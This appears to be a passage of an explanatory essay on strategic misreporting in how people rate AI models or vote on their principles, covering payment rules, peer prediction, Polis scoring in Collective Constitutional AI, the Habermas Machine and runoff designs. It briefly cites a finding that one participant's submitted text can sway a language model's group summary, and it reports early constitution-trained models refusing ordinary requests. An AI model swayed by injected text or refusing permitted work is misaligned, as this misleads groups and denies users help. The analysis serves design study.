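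Under the payment rule, each group pays the difference between what the others would have got without it and what they get with it. If group 2 lies, group 1's value falls from 6 to 1, so group 2 pays 5 and ends up with nothing, whereas honesty would give it 2 at no charge. When both are honest, group 1 pays 3, because group 2 would otherwise have had the gentle model. Because each group pays for the losses it causes the others, honesty is its best choice whatever they report.

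Sun and colleagues put the groups' scores on a common scale, but a group can still gain by scoring its least favourite answer even lower than it really rates it. They tested misreporting with Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. One pair of groups wanted harmlessness and humour, and another wanted faithful summaries and good summaries overall. A group lied by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's scores from its own, and both lies gave it a model it liked better. When payments were added, the charge outweighed the benefit, and honesty was best in every case they report. The test covered only these simple lies, and the team chose among blends of already trained models instead of running full training for each report.

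Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation because the service needs to know which model it would have trained without each group. That requires one extra training run per group, or 40 if each of InstructGPT's contractors counted as a group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The service can reuse models saved during the main run, which adds almost no computation but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the service owing money to some groups. A payment rule that has the same guarantees but needs less computation is unlikely to exist, since Sun and colleagues prove that any truthful payment rule for the most common form of this training differs from theirs only by amounts that don't depend on the group's own report.

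Charging also has weaknesses that better computing would not fix. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* notes that payments of this type are vulnerable to collusion and fake identities. Suppose group 2 in the example above registers as two groups, each claiming that the gentle model is worth 10 and the blunt one nothing. The gentle model wins, and it would still win if either one left, so neither pays anything.

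Raters are also employees or volunteers, who expect to receive money, not pay it. A developer could deduct the charges from a fixed fee, since a payment that doesn't depend on a rater's report doesn't change the rater's incentives. The harder problem is that the method measures preferences in money. A rich person and a poor person may care equally about how a model treats their religion, but the rich person can offer more to influence it. This is acceptable when companies share the cost of a product, but much harder to defend when a developer asks the public what a widely used model should do.

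### Paying for agreement beyond chance

*Peer prediction* pays raters according to how their answers relate to other raters' answers, so it can be used when nobody can check the truth. Simply paying for agreement doesn't work. Suppose two raters judge whether answers are offensive. They both find 8% of the answers offensive and 68% fine, and they disagree on the remaining 24%. Each rater finds 20% of the answers offensive. If both are honest, they agree 76% of the time. But a rater who always answers "fine" will agree with an honest colleague 80% of the time and earn more.

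*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that removes this advantage. A rater gains a point if their answer matches a colleague's answer to the same question and loses a point if that answer matches the colleague's answer to a different, randomly chosen question. The penalty cancels out agreement expected by chance. The table shows average scores per question.

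| Behaviour | Matches on the same question | Matches on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| One always answers "fine", the other is honest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both always answer "fine" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both call the longer half of answers offensive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even a rater who holds what is usually the minority view now does better by reporting honestly. When a rater finds an answer offensive, the colleague has a 40% chance of finding it offensive too, compared with 20% for a random answer, so saying "offensive" earns 0.2 on average, while saying "fine" loses 0.2.

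If everyone always answers "fine", however, nobody can gain by changing alone, because a colleague who gives the same answer every time matches on both questions or neither. This is called an *uninformative equilibrium* because the answers reveal nothing about the material. It would earn raters more than honesty under simple agreement pay, but it earns less under the corrected rule. Stanford describes a family of payments, based on how much one rater's answers reveal about another's, under which honesty earns more than any other pattern except a consistent relabelling, such as everyone swapping "fine" and "offensive".

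That result assumes that raters base their reports only on the judgments the designer asked for. In the last row of the table, they coordinate on length instead, which pays over six times as much as honesty because length is easy to see and produces perfect agreement. Raters who share a chat room could arrange this, but they might also drift into it without planning to.

Employers often pay a bonus only to workers who score above some threshold, and Zhang and colleagues show that this can undo the incentive to be honest. Consider another peer-prediction rule, which gives more points for agreeing on rare answers. In the same example, it would give 5 points for agreeing on "offensive" and 1.25 for agreeing on "fine". An honest rater would average 1.25 points per question, while a rater who always answers "offensive" would average 1. But the honest rater would score 5 on only 8% of questions,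 compared with 20% for the other rater, so a bonus paid only for top scores would reward lying.

For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues propose fixing in advance how many of each answer a rater's record will contain. If a rater says "fine" too often, the scoring rule changes randomly chosen answers to "offensive" until the numbers match, so overusing the popular answer no longer helps. This keeps honesty the best strategy under any payment that rises with the score, as long as a colleague is more likely to reach a judgment when the rater has reached it too. With three or more possible answers, it guarantees only that honesty gives the best average score.

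Peer prediction also usually assumes that raters start with the same expectations about how answers are distributed. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proves that a large and diverse pool can replace this assumption. The paper uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, so it doesn't show how human raters would respond.

Raters who want to influence the model can still lie if they accept lower pay. In the example, calling an offensive answer "fine" lowers a rater's score by an average of 0.4 points. If a point is worth 10 cents, each lie costs 4 cents on average, which would probably deter a bored contractor but not a campaigner. The payments can also penalise sincere minorities. Raters who tend to find offensive what most others find fine will match their colleagues less often than chance and lose money by being honest. For RLHF, Stanford considers simpler checks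 often more practical, including agreement between raters and test questions with known answers, but these put the same pressure on dissenters.

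## Collecting and voting on principles from the public

Neither accuracy scores nor charges work well when a developer asks the public what a model should do, so organisers depend mostly on how they collect, filter and count the votes. In the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a model on principles from the American public. The project is a good case for examining what a participant could gain by misreporting at each stage.

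### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. They used two screening questions to admit only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI and read news about it, because pilot participants without that background had often submitted confused statements. In the instructions, they told participants that the process would produce rules for training a chatbot.

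Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples, and participants had to vote 30 times before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

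The team also removed participants it considered invalid, used the votes to sort the others into two opinion groups, and ranked the statements by a score that is high only if both groups agree. It took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had written for its Claude models. The team then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. Huang and colleagues explain that during training, a grader model compared pairs of answers and selected the one more consistent with a principle.

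A campaign group would have found it hard to get its members into this process, because the survey company controlled the invitations. Open recruitment is riskier. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes a consultation in Taiwan about whether and how Uber should operate there. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, whose incomes were at stake, and advertised on social media. Nearly 2,000 people took part, and their votes split them into a group for Uber and a group against it. Inviting the people most affected adds knowledge that a random sample may lack, but these people also have the strongest reasons to misreport.

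Removing invalid participants protects less against strategic voting. Polis drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements, and an organiser can also look for random clicking, but a strategic participant who votes sincerely on 35 statements and falsely on three would pass both checks.

### What a false vote does to the consensus score

Participants have an incentive to misreport because the statements are linked. Votes on one statement help determine which opinion group a person belongs to, statements compete for attention and space, and the model's behaviour depends on all the principles together. If each statement were independent, participants would have no reason to lie, because a statement either enters the constitution or stays out, and with the opinion groups fixed, an extra "agree" always raises its score.

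To calculate the score, Small and colleagues first estimate the chance that a member of each group agrees with the statement:

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

They then multiply the results for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted. "All votes" includes passes, so a pass lowers the score exactly as much as a "disagree", and someone who wants to defeat a popular principle can pass and pretend to be unsure.

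Suppose 60 members of a large group and 20 members of a small one vote on a statement.

| False votes | Agree in large group | Agree in small group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 of 60 | 14 of 20 | 0.60 |
| Four in the large group | 50 of 60 | 14 of 20 | 0.56 |
| Four in the small group | 54 of 60 | 10 of 20 | 0.44 |

The score gives each member of a small group more influence, to protect minorities from being outvoted. This also makes a false vote from that group more powerful, here almost four times as powerful.

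In Collective Constitutional AI, a few votes could have decided whether a statement was included. The 38,252 votes average at most 139 per surviving statement. Suppose 100 people from the larger group and 39 from the smaller one vote on a statement, and 95 and 33 of them agree. Its score is 0.78, above 0.723, the lowest score of any included statement. Three false votes in the smaller group would lower the score to 0.71, while it would take eight in the larger group to bring it below 0.723. Many statements may have been this vulnerable, since the median score was 0.70.

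Polis would also have to show the three people the statement, and it chooses partly at random what each person sees. They could improve their chances of seeing it by continuing to vote. The average participant voted on fewer than 40 of the 275 statements, so voting on all of them would have taken at least seven times as many votes.

### Voting to join a different group

Polis records each vote as 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". It fills in missing votes with each statement's average, reduces the votes to positions on a two-dimensional map, and groups people whose positions are close together. The anthropologist Connor (2026) points out in *Computing consensus* that the software takes no account of what the statements mean. The head of a Dutch civic association told Connor that his organisation had stopped using Polis after one trial because it saw no substantive connection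 between the statements that the software presented as a consensus.

Because only the pattern of votes determines the groups, a participant can move into another group by changing their votes on statements they don't care about. In the first row of the table, the six people in the large group who disagreed could vote like the small group on enough other statements to join it, while still disagreeing with this one. The large group would then agree by 54 to 0, but only 14 of the small group's 26 members would agree, and the score would fall from 0.60 to 0.53. Supporters could use the same method to raise the score. If ten of the large group's 54 supporters moved instead, it would rise to 0.68. In both cases every vote on the disputed statement is sincere, so an organiser who examined only those votes would find nothing wrong.

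To do this deliberately, people need to know what separates the groups. Polis can show participants a live map of the groups and the statements that divide them, but the organiser can turn it off. Turning it off would probably stop most attempts on an unfamiliar subject, but on a question that divides people along party lines, participants could still guess how the other side votes.

Polis divides voters into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them best. If 90% of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five. A faction that voted distinctively enough to form its own group could therefore push popular statements below a fixed cut-off. Ranking the statements, as Huang and colleagues did, reduces this problem because an additional group lowers the other scores as well.

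### Competing for attention and space

Early votes affect how many people see a statement. Polis picks the next statement for a participant at random, with chances proportional to

[A · (1 − P) · (1 + E) · (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

Here A and P are the estimated chances that someone agrees or passes, E is larger for statements that help place people on the map, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor boosts new statements, starting at 9 and falling towards 1.

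Suppose two statements have the same E and ten votes each, with no passes. Eight people agreed with the first and two with the second, so A is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Polis will show the first statement nine times as often as the second. So a few false "disagree" votes soon after a statement appears can keep most participants from ever voting on it.

The added 1 and 2 keep a statement that few people see from scoring well. Even if everyone who votes agrees with it and the voters are split evenly between two groups, it needs five votes from each group to pass 0.723. But ten allies, five in each group, could get a statement past that score by proposing it just before voting closed, if hardly anyone else saw it in time. An organiser can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of votes from each group.

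The limit of 95 ideas made unrelated statements compete for places. A participant whose favourite was just below the line could help it by voting against an acceptable statement just above the line. This is hard to do without knowing the scores, which is a good reason not to publish them during the vote. A minimum score fixed in advance would remove the incentive, but the organisers would then not know how long the constitution would be. Huang and colleagues wanted it to be about as long as Anthropic's because they weren't sure their training method would work otherwise.

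Participants can also gain an advantage through the statements they write. Someone who proposes one idea in five wordings gives it five chances to succeed without reporting anything false. If each wording had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. Removing duplicates before the vote limits this advantage. Merging them afterwards limits it only partly, because a theme can still end up with several principles. Huang and colleagues reduced ten statements about objectivity to four principles. If training draws principles at random, objectivity comes up four times as often as creativity, which has one principle. Huang and colleagues were unsure about removing duplicates, since repetition may show how many people care about an idea.

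Mild wording also helps a principle gain support. In the Uber consultation, opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but they accepted that taxi services could improve. Someone who understands how a bland principle will affect the model can win votes for it from people who would dislike the effect.

Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important to them. The marks would give some indication of how much people care about each statement, which a simple vote leaves out. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process ignored this information. But if marks are unlimited, a strategic participant should mark everything they want adopted. A fixed number of marks would avoid that, though it would give participants a reason to save their marks for statements close to the cutoff for adoption.

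### Voting on principles while caring about behaviour

Someone who supports a principle may dislike what the model does as a result. Suppose the model will directly answer the earlier question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous only if its constitution includes both the principle of giving full health information and the principle of letting adults judge their own risks. Participants also want a direct answer only if they accept both principles.

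| Participants | Give full health information | Let adults judge their own risks | Answer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Agree | Agree | Yes |
| 30 | Agree | Disagree | No |
| 30 | Disagree | Agree | No |
| Total in favour | 70 | 70 | 40 |

If each principle needs a majority, both pass and the model answers directly, although 60 of the 100 participants don't want it to. Philosophers call this a *discursive dilemma*, in which the majority's views are inconsistent even though each person's views are consistent.

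The people in the second row can prevent the direct answer by voting against full health information, even though they support it. Twenty false votes would leave that principle with 50 votes, one short of a majority. If everyone in the second and third rows votes against both principles, each gets only 40 votes. The developer would conclude that 60% of the public opposes full health information, when the true figure is 30%. With more principles, a majority could even vote down a principle that every participant accepts, if that majority disliked its consequences.

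Whether people have a reason to lie depends on what they care about. A participant who wants the constitution to express the right values should vote sincerely on the principles. One who cares about the painkiller answer may gain by voting falsely on the principles, but would have no reason to lie in a direct vote on the answer. Asking only about behaviour can instead give people who care about the principles a reason to lie. For example, if the principles were worked out from a vote on direct answers, someone in the second row might falsely support direct answers to stop the organisers from dropping the principle about health information.

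A high bar for adoption makes the conflict less likely. A statement with equal support in two groups needed about 85% in each to reach a consensus score of 0.723. If 85% of participants support each principle, at least 55% must support any three of them together, so a majority supports behaviour that requires only those three. For four principles, the guaranteed minimum is only 40%, so a constitution with 75 principles can still produce behaviour that most participants would reject.

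Participants also can't easily foresee how a principle will change a model. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity more than Anthropic's did. On political survey questions, the resulting model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, which Huang and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals. But when asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained the evidence at length, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution declined to answer. Someone who supported objectivity to reduce refusals would have gotten only part of what they wanted.

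Decisions made after the vote also affected the models. Early versions of both were so cautious that they could respond to "hey" with an apology for being harmful. The developers fixed this by giving less weight to the training data about harmlessness. They also used the same training prompts for both constitutions, so some of the public's principles may have had few chances to influence the model. The only clear difference they measured was somewhat less social bias in the public's model.

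Because votes are only loosely connected to the trained model's behaviour, ordinary participants can't tell which false votes would help, and so have little reason to misreport. People who know how the training works have an advantage, but some misreports require only a rough understanding of it. Under the constitution, the model had to be as helpful as possible and also avoid harm, and had to resolve conflicts between the two itself. A participant who wanted a very cautious model could reasonably vote against helpfulness, even if they agreed that an AI should be helpful.

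Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour or asking them to judge particular cases. Examples would help people cast informed votes, but would also make it easier for them to see which false votes would help them get what they want. Judging cases seems better for people who care about behaviour, because it asks about behaviour directly. It works less well if a few cases determine the model's behaviour in many others, since participants then have a reason to vote with those other cases in mind.

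### When a language model drafts the statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had a language model write a single statement for a group to endorse. Their system, built at Google DeepMind, is called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The team tested it on British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but a developer could use the same method to draft principles for a model. Groups of about five people went through these steps:

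1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, averaging 65 words.
2. The system wrote candidate statements, predicted from the opinions how each person would rank them, and held a simulated election.
3. Participants ranked the winners of several such elections, and the same voting rule chose one statement.
4. Each person privately criticised that statement. The system wrote revised versions, and participants ranked those.
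5. Participants chose between the original winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. They also preferred the revised statement to the original in about two-thirds of cases.

The voting rule uses only rankings, so claiming to feel strongly has no direct effect on the count. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites this as an advantage over adding up how strongly people prefer each option.

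Participants might still benefit from exaggerating their written opinions, because these influence which statements the system drafts. Suppose five people want a rule with a strictness of 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and the drafts fall within half a point of the average opinion, 5.4. The group then chooses a draft at 5, the middle person's ideal. If the person at 7 writes as though they wanted 10, the average rises to 6 and the group chooses the mildest draft, which is now at 5.5. That result is half a point closer to what the exaggerator wants, even though exaggerating in the vote itself would have achieved nothing. Real drafts may not follow the average this closely, so a designer would have to measure the effect by changing one opinion at a time.

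Participants could also misreport their views in the critiques. According to the essay, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minority views too much weight. A participant who broadly agreed with a draft might therefore get a larger change by writing as a dissenter. However, this finding is an average across many groups and doesn't show how the system would respond to someone who deliberately pretended to disagree.

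Participants can also submit false rankings, and in a group of five, one ranking can easily decide the winner. But participants write and criticise in private, so they know little about how the others will vote. Tessler and colleagues say that some people in ordinary deliberation may adopt extreme views to gain influence, and that organisers using their system must ensure participants are prepared to contribute in good faith. Gudiño, Contet and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy*, found that text submitted by one participant can sway the summary that a language model writes for the whole group.

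### Giving minorities a veto

The Habermas Machine's voting rule always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, so three people in a group of five can override the other two. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that a search for common ground should guarantee minorities some influence. They propose choosing from the *proportional veto core*, which Moulin introduced in 1981 and which contains every statement that no coalition can block. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than a share 1 − t of the total.

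For example, a coalition with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. In a group of five with 16 drafts, one person can block the three drafts they like least. Two people with the same ranking can block their bottom six, and three can block their bottom nine. To find a statement in the core, each person in turn can strike out the three remaining drafts they like least, which leaves one.

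Someone who strikes honestly under this veto procedure will never end up with one of their three least-liked drafts, whether or not the others report honestly. The procedure protects every possible coalition, while the Polis score protects only the groups that the software identifies. Participants in the veto procedure therefore can't gain by voting their way into a different group. The two methods aren't direct substitutes, though, because the veto procedure picks one statement and Polis was used to pick many.

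Participants can still gain by striking falsely. Suppose three people choose among four drafts, with one strike each. The first person ranks them A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. If everyone is honest, they strike D, C and A in turn, and B wins. But if the first person pretends that B is the worst and strikes it, the others remove D and C, and the first person's favourite, A, wins. The guarantee still holds, because the others get their second choice and nobody gets a draft they strongly dislike.

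The value of a veto also depends on which drafts are in the pool. If one person's exaggerated opinion led the system to write six extreme drafts out of 16, the other four people would have to use half of their 12 strikes to remove them. Chooi and colleagues say that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, having a language model write drafts from the perspectives of randomly drawn members of the population. This should also reduce exaggeration, because no participant's text would have much effect on the pool.

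The pool must also be large enough. By their results, about 30 random drafts give a 95% chance that at least one meets the guarantee to within 10 percentage points, though identifying that draft takes more. With 16 drafts, the margin is about 19 points. In a group of five, each person has 20% of the votes, so a 19-point margin would leave a lone dissenter with almost no guaranteed influence.

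## Choosing how the stages connect

After deciding what people will vote on, a designer must decide how the stages connect. The designer chooses whether people vote once or several times, whether the same people or new ones vote at each stage, whether the first stage passes on two options or more, and whether voters see its totals. Each choice removes some chances to gain by misreporting, and most create others.

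### One ranked ballot or separate rounds

Instead of holding several rounds, an organiser can ask everyone to rank the options once and count the ballots by *instant-runoff voting*, the transferable vote used in the laboratory experiments. This method repeatedly drops the last-placed option and transfers its ballots to each voter's next remaining choice until one option wins.

A single ballot makes pushover votes riskier, because people who falsely rank a weak option first can't return to their favourite later. Suppose 100 people have these preferences about answering directly (A), answering with a warning (B) and declining (C):

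| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 45 | A, B, C |
| 7 | B, A, C |
| 21 | B, C, A |
| 27 | C, B, A |

If everyone votes sincerely, C is eliminated first and B beats A by 55 to 45. A would beat C by 52 to 48, so A's supporters would rather face C. In a two-round runoff, between 2 and 16 of them can make A win by voting for C in the first round and returning to A in the second. With a single ranked ballot, this plan fails because the false ballots still count for C in the final count. Two false ballots are needed to lift C past B, and they leave A and C tied at 50. With three or more, C wins.

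This protection depends on a close contest between A and C. In the earlier pushover example, A would beat C by 75 to 25, so A would still win if a few of its supporters' ballots went to C, and the plan works with a ranked ballot too. Compromise votes also still work with a ranked ballot. In the earlier compromise example, two of C's supporters can elect B by ranking it first.

In a review of American evidence, Eggers and Bouton (2024) conclude that ranked ballots and separate rounds should produce similar results in most circumstances. A ranked ballot removes the need for a second vote. Separate rounds give people more time to examine the finalists, which helps when there are many options and people know little about them, as is likely with proposed principles for an AI. People may also dislike ranking. In one survey experiment they describe, American voters strongly preferred choosing one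 candidate, though the preference was weaker among those who had ranked candidates before.

An organiser with ranked ballots can also use the Benham method, which stops the count as soon as one remaining option beats all the others head to head. According to *Benham, a Condorcet method, compared to Instant Runoff*, this gives strictly fewer opportunities for tactical voting when there are three options. In the compromise example, it elects B immediately, so C's supporters have no reason to lie, but A's supporters now do. If 20 of A's 40 supporters rank B last, C appears to beat B, and no option beats both of the others. The count then drops B, which has the fewest first choices, and A wins. This tactic takes 20 false ballots, whereas two compromise votes change the result under instant runoff.

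### How much people can gain under a ranked ballot

In *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, a post on The Journal of Politics Blog, Eggers and Nowacki measured the incentive to misreport using about 220,000 voters' preferences from 160 election surveys. For each voter, they calculated how much better the best possible ballot would be than a sincere one. They repeated this with different assumptions about how well voters could predict the result and how many other voters were strategic.

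When voters predicted the result fairly precisely and few others were strategic, the average gain was about five times as large under plurality as under instant-runoff voting. The gap was wider when predictions were less precise and strategic voting was more common. But when predictions were precise and everyone else was sincere, a larger share of voters could gain under instant-runoff voting than under plurality. These findings are compatible because individual gains were smaller under instant-runoff voting. For example, if 10% of voters could each gain 10 points under plurality and 20% could each gain 1 point under instant-runoff voting, the average gains across all voters would be 1 point and 0.2 points.

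Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election*, calculated the chance that casting a ballot, rather than abstaining, changes the winner. In highly simplified simulations, this chance was similar under plurality and instant-runoff voting. In the 2023 preprint, Baltz concluded that neither system gives voters a larger incentive to be strategic. The calculation doesn't support this conclusion, because a sincere ballot can also change the winner. The incentive to misreport depends on how often a false ballot would do better than a sincere one, which Eggers and Nowacki measured.

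Baltz also shows that a voter can help elect someone they didn't rank. In an invented version of Alaska's 2022 election for the US House of Representatives, Sarah Palin wins if a certain voter stays at home. If the voter ranks Chris Bye first, Nick Begich second and Palin third, Mary Peltola wins instead. The extra vote saves Bye from elimination, Palin is then eliminated before Bye, and Palin's supporters prefer Peltola. The voter would have got a better result by ranking Palin first.

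Comparisons of many rules also tend to favour instant-runoff voting. It was the least vulnerable to strategy of the eight rules simulated in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011), while approval voting was among the most vulnerable. But Laiho (2026), in *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, found that measures of vulnerability rest on different assumptions and give different results for how manipulable each rule is. Laiho also argues that anyone who uses such a measure to recommend a rule should first explain what harm strategic voting does. A designer might care about lost information, for instance, which a count of manipulable elections doesn't measure.

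### Using approval votes to pick the finalists

An organiser can keep the second round but let people approve as many options as they like in the first. The two options with the most approvals then go to a majority vote. This removes the main reason for compromise votes, because supporters of a weak option can help a stronger one without abandoning their favourite. In the compromise example, C's supporters can sincerely approve both C and B. If everyone else approves only their favourite, B gets 60 approvals, A gets 40 and C gets 31, and B then beats A in the second round.

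But approval voting makes pushover votes easier. In the earlier pushover example, the plan worked in an ordinary runoff only if between 6 and 14 of A's 45 supporters voted for C. With approval ballots, A's supporters can approve C while still approving A. If everyone else approves only their favourite, the plan works when anywhere from 6 to all 45 of A's supporters also approve C. C's supporters can block it without lying by also approving B, their second choice. If 16 of them do so, B is certain to reach the second round and win.

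*Approval with Runoff* (Delemazure, Lang and colleagues, 2022) studies many rules for choosing two finalists from approval ballots and proves that no rule of this type has both of two modest properties. The first is that an option never wins if everyone prefers a particular alternative and at least one person approves that alternative but not the option. The second rules out one kind of manipulation, in which a voter who approves none of the possible winners changes their ballot so that an option they approve might win. The only strategyproof rule the paper examines ignores the approvals and treats every pair as possible finalists.

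One case in their proof has 13 voters. Options a and b have 12 approvals each and c has 11, so a and b are the finalists, and a wins. One voter ranks c first, b second and a last, and approves c and b. If this voter stops approving b, then b and c tie for second place. If c wins the tie, it beats a by 11 to 2. The new ballot still fits the voter's ranking, so an organiser who checked only for contradictory ballots would miss the tactic.

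Near-copies can also take both places in the second round. In another of their examples, 12 of 13 voters approve a and 11 approve b, but 11 prefer b, so b wins the second round. If someone adds a copy of a, the two versions have 12 approvals each and b doesn't reach the second round. This is a danger when participants can submit several wordings of one principle. The organiser could instead choose the pair that gives the most voters at least one option they approve, which here would be b and one version of a. But Delemazure and colleagues prove that any rule that resists copies in this way will sometimes make an option lose because it gained support. Removing duplicates before the vote is probably better.

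The evidence on whether approval voting improves a runoff is mixed. In the laboratory, voters rarely cast contradictory approval ballots and usually elected the Condorcet winner, but their vote had no second round. Delemazure and colleagues also describe a comparison of nine runoff rules by Green-Armytage and Tideman (2020), in which approval with a runoff did slightly better overall than the ordinary runoff but was less resistant to strategy.

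### More finalists and a last two-way vote

Letting more than two options through protects a good compromise that would otherwise narrowly miss the first cut. But if the next round uses plurality, some voters still have to abandon their favorite for the compromise to win. In the compromise example, if A, B and C all advance, B needs the votes of 12 of C's supporters to win, compared with two in the first round of an ordinary runoff. C's supporters have better information by the second round, but many French voters in the same position stayed with a third candidate. Dropping one option at a time, with a new ballot each time, avoids this problem if voters reason backwards from the final round, but it takes many rounds.

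The process should therefore usually end with a vote between two options. Nobody can gain by misreporting in that vote if the result is final, so it gives the developer one comparison it can trust. It also prevents an option from winning if it would lose one-on-one to every other. False votes in earlier stages can still affect which two options reach the final vote.

A developer might also want a final vote between the winning draft and the current rule, so that even a draft that won through manipulation needs majority support to replace the rule. But people voting on the drafts then have to consider which one could win the final vote. Someone who wants any change at all may abandon a draft they like for one with a better chance.

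### A fresh panel for each stage

An organiser can draw a new random panel for each stage, so that nobody votes twice. A person who misreports in the first stage then depends on strangers to produce the result they want in the second.

In the 45–7–21–27 example, suppose A's supporters value A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0. If the same people vote in both stages, pushover votes raise the result's value to them from 5 to 10. Suppose instead that the second panel is a random sample of 100 from a large population with the same preferences. A would then beat C only about 66% of the time. Without pushover votes, A would face B and win about 16% of the time, so the expected gain from pushover votes falls from 5 to about 0.8. A fresh panel offers little protection against them when A is far ahead of C, since almost any sample would choose A.

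Fresh panels can also increase compromise voting. As in Bouton's model, the risk that a new panel will choose a bad finalist gives supporters of a weak favourite a reason to unite early behind a stronger option. The panels are also less precise. A sample of 100 can easily differ from the population by 10 percentage points, so a close result may be due to chance.

New panels are more useful against raters who build up influence on harmless questions so they can use it on a political topic, because different raters would judge that topic. However, the developer has to recruit and train more people.

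### Publishing or hiding interim results

People can tell from published totals which options to abandon. Voters in the laboratory and in Peru moved away from weak candidates after seeing results. Hiding totals until voting ends removes this information, which especially helps against pushover votes because they require accurate numbers. However, people can still use outside polls or their own guesses, and staff who see the totals have an unfair advantage.

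An organiser who holds separate rounds has to reveal the finalists, but doesn't have to reveal how close the others came. If the organiser hides the totals, though, supporters of C in the compromise example might never learn that B needs their help, so a result that most people dislike would stand. Hiding the totals may also keep voters from learning something that would change what they want.

### When a first round shares information

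So far, every voter has had a fixed preference. But people's preferences may depend on a fact they are unsure about. *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, by Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, considers a community voting on a restrictive COVID-19 policy. Some people always support the policy, some always oppose it, and others would support it only if the virus is dangerous. Each person has a private impression of the danger.

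These impressions may be skewed. Suppose 90% of people form a worrying impression if the danger is high, but 60% do so even if it is low. If people whose preference depends on the danger follow their impressions, they will mostly support the policy either way. A strategic voter can do better by recognizing that their vote matters only if the others are evenly split, which is much more likely when the danger is low. The voter should therefore oppose the policy, even if their own impression is worrying.

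If everyone followed this advice, the policy would always fail. If people with a worrying impression supported the policy only 70% of the time, it would get 63% support when the danger was high and 42% when it was low, so the vote would give the right answer. But a group would find it hard to agree on such a mixture. Han (2026), in *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting*, proves that when people would respond to the fact in the same direction, every equilibrium of a large majority vote leads to the decision an informed majority would make, though sincere voting doesn't always do so.

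Han and colleagues propose making the first of two rounds a poll. Its totals are public, but only the second round counts. People whose preference depends on the fact vote according to their impressions in the poll, then use the total to work out what is true. They should support the policy in the second round if the poll shows more support than

S + [ln(P_L / P_H) + C · ln(r_L / r_H)] / ln[(w_H · r_L) / (w_L · r_H)]

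Here S is the number of people who always support the policy, and C is the number whose preference depends on the danger. P is the prior probability of high (H) or low (L) danger, and w and r are the probabilities of a worrying or reassuring impression in each case. Suppose that of 20 voters, five always support the policy, six always oppose it, and nine have a preference that depends on the danger. The prior probability of high danger is 60%, and worrying impressions occur 80% of the time when the danger is high and 60% when it is low. The formula gives 10.95, so those nine voters should support the policy if it gets at least 11 votes in the poll.

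Han and colleagues prove that in large groups, every equilibrium of this process leads to the informed majority's choice with near certainty. The rule is less reliable in small groups. With the 20 voters above, it gives the right decision only about 76% of the time, compared with 60% for always adopting the policy. With 200 voters in the same proportions, the rule is right about 98% of the time.

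People with fixed preferences will still vote for their side in the poll, whatever their impressions, because they want to persuade the others. Open-minded voters can correct for this if they know how many such people there are. If three more people than expected always support the policy, eight votes will look like 11, and the group may adopt the policy by mistake. The poll therefore suits questions where most people would change their minds in response to the same fact, and is much less useful when people disagree mainly about values.

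The team tested the idea by having 40 AI agents, 32 of them open-minded, vote on whether to hire a candidate. When the agents' impressions were not skewed, they always made the right decision under both methods. The table shows how often they decided correctly when impressions were skewed, in 50 votes per setting.

| Model and information | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, exact probabilities | 56% | 88% |
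| DeepSeek R1, vague description | 52% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, exact probabilities | 50% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, vague description | 52% | 50% |

Only R1, a model trained to reason before answering, benefited from the extra round. Both models are now old, and newer ones might use the poll better. The results also suggest that some human voters would need help interpreting the poll, since a total above half may still be evidence against the policy.

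### Whether difficult calculations protect a rule

Some researchers have hoped that a rule could be safe in practice if profitable misreports were too hard to find. Bartholdi and Orlin (1991) proved that, under the single transferable vote, deciding whether a voter can submit a ranking that elects a given candidate is NP-complete, even if the voter knows every other ballot. No known method solves every large case of such a problem quickly.

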